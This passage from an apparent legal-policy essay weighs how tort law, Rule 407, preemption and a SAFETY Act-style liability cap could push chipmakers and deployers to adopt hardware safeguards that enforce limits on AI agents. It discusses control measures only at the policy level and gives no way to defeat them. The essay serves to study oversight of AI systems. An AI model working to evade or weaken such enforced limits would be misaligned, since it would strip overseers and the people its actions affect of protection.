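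Courts can make a safeguard compulsory in practice without a new law. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a federal appeals court held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution. A hospital that gave an agent access to medication records without any enforced limits might lose a lawsuit for the same reason. The precedent is a greater legal risk for deployers and platform operators than for Nvidia, which already offers such a safeguard.

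Legislators have good reasons not to require Sentry itself. It runs only on Nvidia's hardware, so a law requiring it would force Arm's and Intel's customers to buy from Nvidia. No independent party has shown how well it works. An automatic stop can also do damage, for example by halting an agent halfway through ordering blood for an operation.

It would be better for the law to require a result and let companies choose how to achieve it. Anyone who sells an agent could be required to ship it with limits that are on by default and that the agent can't change. OpenShell would be one free way to comply. Separate hardware could be compulsory at first only where a failure would be very serious, such as in laboratories that test models' hacking ability. Nvidia could also act before any law is passed, as it did when it decided to require Fleet Intelligence at some cloud companies.

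A new law would also have to specify whether a company that complies with it can still be sued. Alexis Geier was injured in a 1987 Honda that had no airbag, and in 2000 the Supreme Court blocked her claim because federal rules had deliberately let carmakers choose between several kinds of restraint. Without a clear clause, a weak standard for agents could leave victims worse off than they would be with no standard.

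### The fear of being sued for a safeguard

If companies can be sued when their safeguards fail but not for offering none, their safest legal strategy may be to offer none. Suppose agents running on one designer's chips cause 100 accidents a year, each costing outsiders $1 million, and a safeguard that costs $5 million a year would prevent 90 of them. The safeguard would leave society a net $85 million better off each year. But if the designer had to pay for the ten accidents the safeguard missed, adding it would cost the designer $15 million a year, while leaving it out would cost nothing.

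Whether this deters the designer depends on its customers. Customers who are liable for the accidents will pay more for the chip because the safeguard saves them up to $100 million, but those who seldom have to compensate anyone won't. The fear is therefore most justified where the law is already too lenient on deployers. It is also less justified under section 324A than under strict liability, because the designer owes damages only for accidents caused by its carelessness. If carelessness explains only two of the ten missed accidents, the designer owes $2 million.

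A company might also worry that adding a safeguard would look like an admission that its older products were unsafe. Federal courts mostly don't let victims use a safeguard that way. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a victim can't use an improvement made after an injury to prove that the company was careless or its earlier product defective. Hugging Face therefore couldn't cite the September launch to prove that the chips OpenAI used in July were defective, but someone injured in 2027 could cite it, because the safeguard already existed by then.

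Nvidia's July post *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* asked policymakers to treat open models and security tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Nvidia was arguing against restrictions on open AI and didn't ask for protection from lawsuits, but other companies may well seek such protection as agents cause more accidents.

Congress has granted such protection before, with conditions. After September 11, 2001, makers of security equipment feared ruinous claims if their products failed to stop another attack. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, they can submit a product to the Department of Homeland Security for evaluation. If the department approves it, the company must carry insurance, and it can't owe more than the insured amount after a terrorist attack. A similar law for agent safeguards would limit Nvidia's risk and give customers the independent evaluation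 that the platform lacks. Victims would bear any loss above the limit, so the required insurance would have to cover a failure that hits many hospitals on the same night.
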